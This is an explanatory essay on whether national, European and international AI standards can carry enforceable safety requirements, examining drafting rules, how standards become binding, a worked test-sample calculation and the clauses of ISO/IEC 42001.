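# Can fragmented national AI standards carry meaningful safety requirements?

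## What an AI standard is and how it comes to bind anyone

A technical standard is a published document of rules or guidance for a product, a process or an organisation. Standards specify the pitch of a screw thread and the size of a shipping container, for example. Since the late 2010s, committees have also been writing standards for artificial intelligence, on topics such as vocabulary, data quality, testing, and how companies manage the risks of the AI systems they build or use. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or a contract requires it.

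Legislators rely on standards because statutes are poorly suited to technical detail. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out general requirements for companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. These companies must manage risks, allow for human oversight and make their systems robust. The European Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies to supply the detail in documents on ten subjects, including risk management, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity. Much of what "robust" will mean to an engineer therefore depends on a technical committee of experts from industry, universities and civil society.

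### Who writes standards

Each country has a national standards body, such as BSI in Britain, DIN in Germany or ANSI in the United States, which gathers domestic opinion and votes in international standards organisations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) bring these national bodies together worldwide. Their shared drafting rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2 (2021), reserve the word "standard" for a document based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, but not necessarily unanimity. An AI company's own safety policy does not meet this definition, however detailed it is.

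ISO and IEC jointly develop information technology standards. Their AI subcommittee, SC 42, dates from 2017, and ANSI provides its secretariat. Each participating country has one vote. ISO also lists 26 outside organisations, including the OECD, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation, that can comment on drafts and propose projects but cannot vote. In November 2024, the heads of SC 42's five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Delegates whose governments regulate AI quite differently therefore negotiate the same drafts.

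Europe has a layer between the national and international standards bodies. EU law recognises CEN, CENELEC (for electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications) as European standards organisations. CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization* reports 43 national members in 34 countries, including every EU state. In 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, with a Danish secretariat. Its job is to adopt international AI standards from SC 42 and elsewhere, and to write European ones where EU law or European needs call for them. Other organisations, including IEEE, the engineers' association, publish standards outside this hierarchy.

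### From proposal to publication

Suppose BSI wants an international standard to include this invented requirement: "The system shall cease all action within two seconds of an operator's halt command." Since 5 October 2026, a single rulebook has governed the process in both ISO and IEC. ISO (2026) announced the change to its members in May, and ISO/IEC (2026) set out the stages.

BSI first submits a proposal, and the committee's participating members normally have 12 weeks to vote on whether to start. A preliminary stage of up to 24 months can come before the proposal if the subject is not yet mature. If the members agree to start, a working group of experts writes a working draft. National standards bodies nominate most of these experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity. The draft goes to the whole committee for 8 to 16 weeks of comments. The working group revises it, perhaps several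 times, until the chair judges that there is consensus.

The text then goes through up to two ballots. In the first, called the enquiry, every national standards body has 12 weeks to vote, whether or not it sits on the committee, and a body that votes no must give technical reasons. The second is a six-week vote on the final draft, which is skipped if the enquiry succeeded and the committee has made no technical changes since. The standard is published within six weeks of approval. A project has 36 months to reach the final ballot, a period that spans several generations of AI models. If it misses that deadline it lapses, though it can receive one extension of up to a year.

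The middle of this process matters most for BSI's clause. While the draft is in the working group or the committee, opponents can change "two seconds" to "a reasonable time". Nobody may make technical changes at the final ballot, so a country that objects to the weakened clause can only vote against the entire document.

The European path is similar, with a 12-week enquiry and an eight-week Formal Vote, and it is no quicker. CEN-CENELEC put average drafting time at 2.6 to 2.7 years, even for standards that don't need the extra checks required to support an EU law.

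### What each kind of document may demand

If a committee's members cannot agree, or the subject is changing too fast, they can publish a lesser document instead of a standard. The type of document determines whether BSI's clause can appear as a requirement.

| Document | When a committee publishes one | May it contain requirements? | Can conflicting national standards remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
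| International Standard | Members have agreed on the content | Yes | Yes, because national adoption is optional |
| European Standard | European members have agreed on the content | Yes | No, national standards bodies must withdraw them |
| Technical Specification | The subject is still developing, or support for a standard is lacking | Yes | Yes, and rival Technical Specifications can coexist |
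| Publicly Available Specification (ISO and IEC) | The market needs a text urgently | Yes | Yes, and the document lasts six years at most |
| Technical Report | The committee wants to share information, such as a survey of current practice | No | Yes, because it asks for nothing |

Under the ISO/IEC rules, a Technical Report may not contain requirements or even recommendations. If a committee published one describing how various companies halt their systems, no company could be in breach of it. An International Standard can also consist entirely of advice, because the definition of a standard covers guidelines as well as rules.

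The verb in a clause determines whether it is a rule or advice. "Shall" marks a requirement, which ISO/IEC define as a verifiable criterion that allows no deviation by anyone claiming conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation. If the committee's final wording of BSI's clause is "the system should cease all action within two seconds", a company whose system keeps running for ten minutes can still claim to conform. "May" gives permission, and drafters reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a law of nature. KAN (2015), the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, urged committees to choose these verbs carefully, since a careless choice gives users unintended room for interpretation.

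Drafters must also leave out any requirement that nobody can verify. The Directives rule out phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective. "Promptly" ought to be ruled out for the same reason, but a time limit of two seconds is verifiable because it can be measured.

### Rules for the product and rules for the company

A clause that uses "shall" can still put no limit on what the product does. Unlike BSI's clause, this one regulates only the organisation's process: "The organisation shall establish a process for deciding how operators can halt its systems, and shall keep records of those decisions." That is the style of a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation sets policy, assesses risk and keeps records. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the best-known example for AI. A company whose system stops in two seconds and one whose system stops in two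 minutes can both satisfy the clause, provided each followed its own process. The clause is still useful because somebody in the company has to make a decision and an auditor can ask to see it.

The European Commission concluded that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the AI Act requires, and asked for a separate European standard.

For products, ISO and IEC tell drafters to specify performance rather than design whenever they can. In their example, a design requirement for a table would specify four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would set the load and push the table has to withstand and let the maker choose the legs. They also usually prefer tests on the finished product to rules about how to manufacture it, though they acknowledge that performance tests can be slow and expensive.

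They also let suppliers of complicated items provide a list of performance data instead when a full set of performance requirements is impractical. Many AI developers would find that attractive, since they would disclose performance without having to meet a limit. But the same passage calls the approach "not acceptable in the case of health and safety requirements". A delegate who wants a limit on an AI system can cite that sentence, though colleagues may well dispute that the limit concerns health and safety.

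### How a text moves between the layers

National and international standards can draw on each other. An international committee can build on an existing national standard, and any member of ISO or IEC may republish an international text as its own national standard, though members outside Europe can decline to do so. To make adoption easy, ISO/IEC require committees to write texts that every country could adopt without change, and to include only characteristics "suitable for international acceptance". Where laws or social conditions differ, the committee may offer several options. These rules can weaken safety requirements. A demanding clause that one large country rejects looks unsuitable for international acceptance, and options let the least demanding country keep its preference.

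Cooperation agreements allow one text to go through both the international and European systems. CEN has the Vienna Agreement with ISO, and CENELEC has the Frankfurt Agreement with IEC. Under these agreements, an international committee can draft a standard while the European members vote on it in parallel. This has become the normal source of European standards in electrical engineering. Around 2015, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI reported that 72% of CENELEC's documents were identical to IEC standards. The process has gone less smoothly for AI, as the Commission's verdict on ISO/IEC 42001 shows.

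National adoption of European Standards is mandatory. Under the 2026 CEN-CENELEC regulations, every member bound by the vote must publish a new European Standard as an identical national standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, so one text replaces 34 national ones.

The duty begins before publication, on the day CEN or CENELEC adopts a project. From then on, a rule called standstill stops members from publishing a new or revised national standard on the same subject without permission. Once the European Standard exists, a national text may not add requirements within its scope. If the European Standard allowed two seconds for a halt command to take effect, DIN could not publish a German standard requiring one second. A member that discovers an urgent safety problem has to propose an amendment to the European text, and the members then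 vote on it within four months.

This duty has limits. Standstill does not normally apply to Technical Specifications. CEN's *Implementation of European Standards* acknowledges that the market may still need the parts of a national standard that fall outside the European one's scope, so how much of its own standard a country can keep can depend on how the European scope clause is worded. The duty also falls on standards bodies, which cannot repeal laws, so a parliament that wants a one-second halt can still legislate for it, subject to EU law.

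### How a voluntary text becomes binding

According to the ISO/IEC drafting rules, a document such as a standard "does not in itself impose any obligation upon anyone to follow it". Committees also may not write legal requirements into a standard, so any obligation to comply has to come from outside the standard.

Legislators can make a standard binding by ordering compliance with it. For example, the National Fire Protection Association, a private American non-profit, publishes the National Electrical Code. The code has no legal force of its own, but states and cities adopt it as law, and an inspector can then refuse to approve a house whose wiring departs from it.

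In the EU, following a standard is usually voluntary. A company that follows a harmonised standard (a European Standard developed at the Commission's request) can gain a presumption that it meets the parts of the law the standard covers, while other companies can prove compliance in another way. About 30% of CEN and CENELEC standards start from a Commission request. The arrangement works only if the law states its requirements clearly. Regulation 1025/2012, which governs the system, calls for precise definitions of the legal requirements so that standards bodies do not misinterpret them (European Union, 2012).

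Buyers can create obligations without legislation. A ministry can refuse bids from AI suppliers that are not certified to a given standard. A bank can put the same condition into its contract with a software vendor and sue if the vendor then departs from the standard.

Courts are the least predictable way for a standard to become binding. In a negligence case, the judge asks what a reasonably careful company would have done, and the injured party's lawyer can offer a published standard as evidence, even if the defendant never agreed to follow it. Even a recommendation worded as "should" can carry some weight, because it records what experts thought sensible. A standard can also help the defendant. A company that complied with a weak standard will argue that it did everything its industry expected, which is a reasonable argument, though a court need not accept it.

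The text makes compulsory only what it words as a requirement when it becomes binding by any other route. A law that cites a document full of recommendations, worded with "should", therefore makes very little compulsory.

### Two expectations about fragmentation

From here on, "safety requirement" means a clause that obliges someone to do or achieve something that reduces harm, where an outsider can show when it has been breached. BSI's two-second halt is an example. The question is whether such clauses can survive when national, European and international committees each write AI standards and disagree.

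One view is that fragmentation helps. If SC 42 only recommends a measure ("should"), a stricter body can still require it ("shall"), and a government can cite the stricter text. Companies that want to sell in that market will then have to meet it, and some may find it cheaper to build one version of their system for every market. On this view, the danger would be a single worldwide standard, because it would limit every country to what the most reluctant members accepted.

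The opposite view is that companies will choose the weakest standard available. Standards are voluntary, rival specifications can coexist, and a customer who asks for proof of good AI practice may not know the difference between certificates. The drafting rules partly support this view, since they direct committees to take account of market conditions, and a note describes a tension between what is technically feasible and what the market will pay for.

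In Europe, a national standards body cannot set stricter requirements within the scope of a European Standard, and a company cannot shop among 34 national versions for an easier one. Elsewhere, much depends on who chooses the standard. A supplier must meet the standard that a law or tender specifies, but it can pick one itself if the law or tender asks only for compliance with "a recognised AI standard".

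## How to test whether a clause is a safety requirement

A legislator or buyer who picks a standard has to tell strict clauses from weak ones, and the two can look alike. Five questions help, taken in this order:

1. Is the clause mandatory?
2. Does it bind the product, or only the organisation?
3. Who sets the acceptable level of risk, the standard or the company?
4. Is there a repeatable test with a pass mark?
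5. Could an outsider show a breach?

A clause that fails the first or last question is not a safety requirement, because nobody has to follow it or nobody can prove that a company broke it. The middle three questions show how much the clause demands. A clause can fail one of them and still be worth having, but each failure leaves a decision to the company that the clause is supposed to constrain.

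The five questions are useful only if following the clause would reduce harm. The clause "The organisation shall number the pages of its risk file" is mandatory and easy to check, but following it would not reduce harm.

### The Commission's checklist

Much of this test comes from the European Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards. A harmonised standard gives companies a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said it will decide whether to cite the AI standards using criteria it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under these criteria, a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices". Its tests should be reproducible and show objectively whether a product complies. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence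 or resources.

Outside consultants often do this review, but for AI the Commission has chosen to use its own staff. In a trial run in February 2025, about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the draft standards for the AI Act. One of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

The European Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016), a guide for its officials, describes typical defects in standards. Some standards provide a method of assessment "but not the result to be achieved". Others give companies a choice the legislator did not give them, or refer to another standard in a way that leaves the reader with a subjective decision. A single clear failure should normally keep a standard out of the Official Journal, though the Commission can instead publish it with a notice that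 withholds the presumption of conformity for the legal requirement concerned.

CEN-CENELEC's *Drafting for compliance* (2025), a set of slides for people who write health equipment standards, describes using the common checklist during drafting as highly recommended but not mandatory. The checklist also compares a standard with the law, so it cannot fill gaps in the law. If the law does not set an acceptable level of risk, a standard may pass the review without setting one either. The test here therefore includes a separate question about who sets the level of risk.

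### Mandatory wording, and whom it binds

The word "shall" is the first thing to look for. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, advised standards writers in 2024 that documents containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. But the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* also warned that piling up abstract requirements is highly counterproductive. Some guidance is openly provisional, such as the non-binding robustness guide that Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers companies until the European standards are ready.

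"Shall" can still introduce a very weak duty. A company that "shall consider" a risk has complied once it has thought about it. "Where appropriate" has a similar effect, because the company usually decides what is appropriate. According to its abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* listing, Europe's draft AI cybersecurity standard covers measures against attacks such as data poisoning "where appropriate". The standard is also meant to provide "objective criteria" for decisions about technical solutions, which could remove most of the company's discretion if they are tight.

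The second question is harder to apply in Europe than it appears in the checklist. The AI Act requires companies to run a risk management system and a quality management system, so some of its standards have to address the organisation, as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* does for quality management. Under the Commission's 2016 guide, management-system requirements are a problem only when the Commission has not asked for them, so a process clause in such a standard is not a legal defect.

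The JRC still wanted these process standards to focus on the product. It observed that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank's risk process could work well for the bank without protecting a loan applicant whom its system wrongly rejects.

### Who sets the limit

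JTC 21's draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, went out for enquiry in May 2026. The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to the preview in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. The draft defines acceptable risk as risk that is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". Two companies selling similar hiring tools could read those values differently, set different limits, and both conform.

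The draft still requires a good deal, including a process for setting the criteria, test plans and test reports that follow its rules, and a file of the company's records. Once a company writes down a limit, an auditor can hold the company to it. The text may also change, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of the draft, is now labelled "withdrawn".

ISO 14971, the long-standing risk management standard for medical devices, also lets manufacturers set acceptable risk levels. But many medical devices must also meet product standards with numerical limits, for example on how much electric current may leak into a patient. AI systems have few product standards of that kind, so the company's own limit may be the only one.

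### Tests that an outsider can repeat

A test needs both a method and a pass mark. SC 42 is drafting an ISO/IEC standard for assessing neural networks, and the draft's scope describes a statistical method for assessing their robustness. A company could follow such a method exactly and get a terrible result without breaching any requirement, unless another document sets the result it has to reach.

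CENELEC's *Drafting EN IEC standards for citation in the OJEU* tells committees to include verifiable requirements and test methods. ISO/IEC (2026) guidance on writing documents for conformity assessment also covers both.

The ISO/IEC Directives also prohibit a requirement on a product's reliability if no known test can verify the claim "in a reasonably short time", even if the manufacturer guarantees it. Under this rule, a safety advocate can't ask for a clause saying that a system "shall never give dangerous advice", because no number of tests can show that it never will.

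A repeatable test is useless to outsiders if only the company has the test data. To show a breach, a regulator, customer or independent laboratory needs access to the system, suitable test material and a record of what the company claimed. For the two-second halt command, a copy of the system and a stopwatch would be enough. For a duty to train staff "adequately", the outsider would see the training records and then have to argue about what "adequately" means. Auditors also usually look at only a sample of such records.

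### Rewriting a weak clause

A clause might read "The organisation should consider robustness". Robustness means, roughly, that a system keeps working when conditions are worse than ideal. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards for the AI Act, argues that the word has no fixed meaning until somebody specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable, what disturbances the system must withstand, and where it will operate. It adds that the planned European standards are not yet this detailed.

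So the rewriting has to start from a particular system, such as an AI that listens to emergency calls and ranks them by urgency. Its worst failure is ranking a life-threatening call as non-urgent. The disturbances include background noise, a bad line and unfamiliar accents.

| Wording | What a company could do and still claim to conform |
|---|---|
| The organisation should consider robustness. | Nothing at all |
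| The organisation shall consider robustness. | Discuss it at one meeting and keep the minutes |
| The system shall be robust. | Call the system robust, since nobody can measure the word |
| The system shall recognise life-threatening calls despite noise, a bad line or an unfamiliar accent. | Miss some calls and argue that no system is perfect |
| The system shall miss no more life-threatening calls than the limit set by the provider. | Set the limit at 1 in 10 |
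| The system shall miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 life-threatening calls. | Test it on clear recordings of its own choosing |
| The system shall miss none of 2,995 life-threatening calls that an independent tester draws at random from recent calls at the centres that will use it. | Rank every call as urgent |

The last row has a pass mark and a test, but a system that ranks every call as urgent would pass it and be of no help to a dispatcher. The clause therefore needs a second limit, on false alarms. A complete version might read:

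> The system shall rank fewer than 1 in 1,000 life-threatening calls as non-urgent. To verify this, an independent tester shall draw 2,995 life-threatening calls at random from the past year at the centres that will use the system. The system shall rank all of them as urgent. The tester shall also draw 1,000 non-urgent calls in the same way, and the system shall rank no more than 300 of them as urgent.

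The numbers are invented, and a real committee would need evidence from dispatchers to choose them, but the clause passes all five questions. However, it is much longer than the original sentence and applies to only one kind of system, which explains why committees writing for every industry tend to avoid clauses like it.

### Where the figure of 2,995 comes from

Suppose the system misses exactly 1 in 1,000 life-threatening calls, which is just too many. Its chance of handling any one call correctly is 0.999, and its chance of handling n independent calls correctly is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. The test should make it unlikely that such a system passes by luck. At 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

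0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

The tester therefore needs 2,995 calls without a miss. Dividing three by the failure rate gives a quick approximation, here 3,000.

The calculation holds only if the trials are independent and reflect the conditions of use. If the tester took 100 calls and made 30 slightly altered copies of each, the 3,000 recordings might contain little more information than the original 100 calls. A perfect score on 100 independent calls shows only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100. If the recordings came from a quiet studio, the result would be weak evidence about calls from a roadside.

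An average can also hide a group of callers whom the system serves badly. If 2% of callers have an accent that the system handles poorly, and it misses 1 in 50 of their life-threatening calls, those misses add only 0.4 per 1,000 to the overall rate, so the system could stay within its limit. To protect these callers, the clause would have to apply the limit to them separately, which would require another 2,995 calls from that group.

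Retries are another loophole. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing each time. If the company can try ten times with fresh samples and report only the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 40%. A well-written clause would require the company to report every attempt.

The test can also fail good systems. A system that misses 1 in 2,000 calls, half the permitted rate, would pass only about 22% of the time, and one that misses 1 in 10,000 would pass about 74% of the time. The committee could allow one miss and increase the sample to about 4,740 calls, which would be fairer to the company at the same confidence but cost more. Strictly speaking, the company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

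### A standard that uses numbers

Industrial safety engineers have used numerical targets for decades. IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. The standard sets the goal for each function using safety integrity levels (SILs), which have numerical criteria for failure, according to a handbook from VDE Verlag, a German technical publisher. The middle column below shows the limits that Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists for the four levels when a function operates at most once a year. The right-hand column applies the calculation from the emergency calls example.

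| Level | Dangerous failures must be below | Failure-free trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 demands | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | 29,956 |

Under IEC 61508, engineers assess a hazard and choose the safety integrity level (SIL) needed to reduce its risk to what they are prepared to tolerate. The standard leaves that choice to them but fixes what each level means, so a company can't claim SIL 3 for a function that fails once in 50 demands. An AI standard could copy this arrangement where committee members can't agree on a single limit.

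For functions in frequent or continuous use, safety integrity level (SIL) 3 in IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 30 million failure-free hours, or some 3,400 years on one device. Engineers instead estimate hardware failure rates by analysing the device. For design errors, including software errors, the standard relies heavily on a disciplined development process. Critics complain that this can become circular, with a company declaring its software SIL 3 because it followed the process for SIL 3.

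So even the best-known example of numerical safety targets depends partly on process duties. It also benefits from decades of experience with relays, valves and sensors, which fail in fairly well-understood ways. Nobody has comparable failure data for the parts of a neural network.

### When a process duty is the stronger clause

Some people who want strict AI standards doubt that fixed thresholds can deliver them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) accepted that a standard may not be able to set accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It proposed general requirements that would make companies show that the metrics and thresholds they chose are appropriate and effective.

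The difficulty is greater for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, because people use them for almost anything, whereas high-risk systems have an intended purpose. The Commission's request for standards leaves out the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) reported in *European AI Standards* that the Commission had not requested any standards for these models and was working on a Code of Practice instead.

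One problem is measurement. The tester of the emergency system can sample from a year of real calls, but nobody can list the future uses of a general-purpose model, so it's unclear what a random sample should be drawn from. Malicious users make this worse because they search for a request that works instead of choosing requests at random, and they can then repeat and share it. A model that refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests in a test may offer little protection against someone willing to try 5,000 variations.

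A threshold can also go out of date before it takes effect, because drafting is slow. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains, EU legislators expect standards bodies to update their standards when the state of the art changes. But an update needs agreement too, and companies that already meet the old limit have little reason to hurry.

If a standard names a public test, developers can game it by training their models on it, and a good score may then be weak evidence of how the models behave elsewhere. An outside laboratory could keep the test questions secret, but companies would then have to trust its choice of questions, and it would need new ones as the old ones leaked.

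For these reasons a process duty may constrain a general-purpose model more effectively, provided that the company has to disclose its evidence. For example:

> Before each release, the provider shall state the highest failure rate it will accept for each listed hazard. It shall then test the model and publish its methods and all results. It shall not release a model that exceeds a stated rate.

The company sets the limit here, which is a weakness. But an outsider can show a breach if the results are missing, if the company changed the limit after seeing them, or if it released a model that failed. Critics can also compare rival companies' limits and embarrass the company with the laxest one. By contrast, a clause might require a model to score at least 80% on test X when every current model already scores 95%. That clause has a pass mark set by the standard and a repeatable test, but no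 company would have to change anything to meet it.

Disclosure only works if the figures are comparable. The ISO/IEC Directives require an ordinary standard that asks suppliers to state their own figures to specify how to measure and state them. Without such a rule, one developer could count a partial answer to a dangerous request as a failure while another counted it as a success.

The case for thresholds is strongest when a system has a defined task, people can agree on what counts as a failure, and a tester can draw enough trials from the conditions of use. The emergency call system meets those conditions. In such cases, a company that asks to set its own limit should have to explain why. Some properties of general-purpose models also qualify, such as how long a model takes to stop after a halt command, which a tester can time whatever else the model can do.

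Process duties are easiest to justify when nobody can define the range of uses or when the worst failures are too rare to measure. Even then, the duty has to include a limit stated in advance, published results and a consequence for the product. If drafters drop those parts, the result is an ordinary management-system clause like those in ISO/IEC 42001.

Galisai (2026) proposes using both kinds of clause in separate layers. General standards would set process duties and specify what evidence companies must produce, while sector profiles would set thresholds. *Lost in Vagueness* also recommends several layers. This seems the most practical arrangement for Europe, since a profile for dispatch systems could include the emergency call clause without imposing it on makers of hiring tools.

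Its weak point is timing, because the general layer comes first and companies can end up setting their own limits for years while they wait for the profiles. Even the general layer is late for robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for the European standard on that subject gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date.

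## What the international AI committee, SC 42, has produced

By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 documents on AI and was working on another 48. Only four of the published documents set requirements, according to their scope statements, and none of the four limits what an AI system may do. Most of the rest define terms, survey a subject or give advice.

### How the committee grew

JTC 1, the ISO and IEC committee for information technology, proposed SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok and appointed Wael William Diab, an American, as its chair. SC 42 first met in April 2018, according to JTC 1. Diab is still the chair, and ISO lists his term as running through the end of 2027.

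The committee's scope is standardisation "in the area of Artificial Intelligence". Its two specific tasks are to lead JTC 1's AI programme and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that work on AI applications. The scope does not mention safety. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office, shows that JTC 21's scope includes supporting EU legislation and values. A JTC 21 delegate who wants a strict limit can point to a law it would serve, while an SC 42 delegate has to persuade the others that the limit is a good idea.

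In December 2020, ISO listed SC 42 as having 6 published documents, 22 in development, 31 participating members and 16 observers. By October 2023 it had 20 published documents, 39 active projects, 37 participating members and 23 observers, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Chair Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (2024). A third of the member countries were developing countries. Since then the committee has published a document about every six weeks. The number of outside organisations that can comment on its drafts grew from 8 in 2020 to 26 in 2026.

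Some governments treat this kind of output as an achievement in itself. In November 2026 China's market regulator announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 foundational and 49 sector-specific (People's Daily, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). That total must include work outside SC 42, which has published far fewer than 78. A government that counts standards this way has a reason to start new ones, whether or not they require anyone to do anything.

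### Sorting the catalogue

The table below sorts the 44 documents using ISO's June 2026 catalogue and the scope statements in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. It includes a report on benchmarking that was about to be published in June. A few documents could reasonably go in a different row.

| Group | Documents | Scope announces requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, taxonomies and architectures | 7 | 0 | ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary |
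| Surveys and use cases | 10 | 0 | TR 24028, on trustworthiness |
| Guidance and process descriptions | 10 | 0 | ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management |
| Management systems | 2 | 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Data quality and data handling | 7 | 1 | ISO/IEC 5259-3, on managing data quality |
| Testing and quality measurement | 7 | 1 | TS 42119-2, on testing AI systems |
| Functional safety | 1 | 0 | TR 5469 |
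| Total | 44 | 4 | |

At least 14 of the 44 are Technical Reports, which are not allowed to contain requirements. The figure of four is a minimum, because a scope statement doesn't list every "shall" in the text. For example, a document that "specifies methodologies" for measuring how well a system classifies things may set exact procedures for testers to follow, without setting a level of performance the system has to reach.

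The committee's early publications had little to do with safety limits. Five of the six documents it had published by December 2020 were about big data, including a 252-page collection of use cases. The sixth, TR 24028, surveyed trustworthiness in AI, but its scope expressly excluded specifying levels of trustworthiness.

Of the four documents with requirements, ISO/IEC 42006 applies to the firms that audit and certify AI management systems. ISO/IEC 5259-3 applies to organisations that manage data for machine learning, but its scope excludes "a detailed process, methods or metrics". SC 42 defines data quality as whether data meets the organisation's own requirements, so data can count as high quality even when those requirements are low. TS 42119-2 applies an existing series of software testing standards to AI, and testers choose techniques based on the risks they have identified. The fourth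 document, ISO/IEC 42001, needs a closer look because companies can be certified against it and show the certificate to customers and regulators.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 obliges a company to do

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. To conform to ISO/IEC 42001, in full *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), it has to:

1. identify who has an interest in its AI and decide which of their requirements it will address;
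2. set the boundaries of its management system and write them down;
3. adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities;
4. set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks;
5. assess and treat the risks, and assess the tool's impact on people and society;
6. choose its controls and justify the choice;
7. monitor the results, audit itself and correct any failures.

All seven steps are mandatory, but most end in a decision by the company. In the first step, for example, a trade union might want the company to explain every rejection. The company must decide whether that demand is relevant and whether the management system will address it, and it can answer no to both questions. In the second step, the company can limit the management system to one part of the business, so a customer who sees a certificate should check which products it covers.

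The fourth step matters most for safety. The text requires the organisation to "establish and maintain AI risk criteria" but, like Europe's draft prEN 18228, lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. One company could accept a system that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, while another could accept only 2%.

The sixth step relies on Annex A, a list of reference controls. A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as setting an AI policy or allocating roles. ISO/IEC label the annex "normative", which makes it part of the rules rather than background information. Even so, according to a note, an organisation may not need every control and may add its own. The organisation records its choices in a "statement of applicability", with reasons for including or excluding each control. An auditor can easily show a breach if the statement is missing, but would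 find it much harder if the reasons are merely poor.

ISO/IEC 42001 passes the first and last of the five questions from the previous section. Its clauses are mandatory, and an outsider with access to the records could show that a company has no risk criteria or never assessed its tool's impact. The impact assessment can also reduce harm, because the definition requires the organisation to address the effects it identifies. Some of the clauses therefore count as safety requirements, though weak ones. The standard fails the middle three questions because it binds the organisation, lets the company set the level of risk and contains no performance test for the AI system.

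It also falls short of the process duty suggested earlier for general-purpose models, which combined a limit stated in advance, published results and a consequence for the product. The risk criteria are a limit of sorts. However, the company only has to make its AI policy available to interested parties "as appropriate", which is much less than publishing test results. When it finds a risk that needs attention, it must plan actions, carry them out and evaluate whether they worked, which is a weaker requirement than a ban on releasing the tool.

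### Why the European Commission rejected it

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that ensures they comply with the Act. The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this purpose, even though the standard was already available and auditors could check compliance with it. It did so because it found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems.

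ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", with a note that the effect can be positive or negative. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose a bank's lending model saves €5 million a year in bad loans but wrongly rejects 300 people who would have repaid. Under the ISO definition, the possible savings and the possible rejections are both risks, which the bank manages in pursuit of its objectives, while the Act's definition excludes the savings.

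The difference is easy to exaggerate. ISO/IEC 42001 does not call for the bank to weigh its savings against the harm to applicants, and the impact assessment covers those applicants. A conscientious bank could satisfy both texts with one set of procedures, but a less conscientious one could still aim its system mainly at its own business goals.

Part of the mismatch between SC 42's definition of risk and the Act's comes from a template that ISO uses for management-system standards in every industry. These standards share clause titles, core definitions and much of their text so that a company can run its quality, security and AI systems together. An SC 42 delegate who wanted the Act's definition would have had to challenge that template as well as persuade the rest of the committee. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that SC 42's members watered down the definition to reach agreement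 on AI.

Despite the Commission's ruling, CEN approved the standard unchanged as a European Standard on 13 March 2026, and national standards bodies had until September to withdraw any conflicting national standards. A company can now present a certificate for "EN ISO/IEC 42001", but this gives no presumption of conformity with Article 17, even though the European prefix makes it sound like compliance with EU law. JTC 21 wrote a separate standard for that purpose, EN 18286, which Portail Qualité lists among its publications.

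### Risk guidance and tests without pass marks

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, covers AI risk management in more detail. It describes how organisations can build risk management into their activities, and its guidance can be customised to "any organization and its context". Because it contains only guidance, a company could ignore half of it without breaching any requirement, so it fails the first of the five questions.

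Guidance can still influence what a company does under a mandatory clause. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment, and its notes refer to ISO/IEC 23894 for advice on carrying one out. Similarly, ISO/IEC 42001 requires impact assessments, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42005, offers advice on when and how to do them. A legislator who wanted thorough assessments could make parts of that advice compulsory, but would first have to change "should" to "shall".

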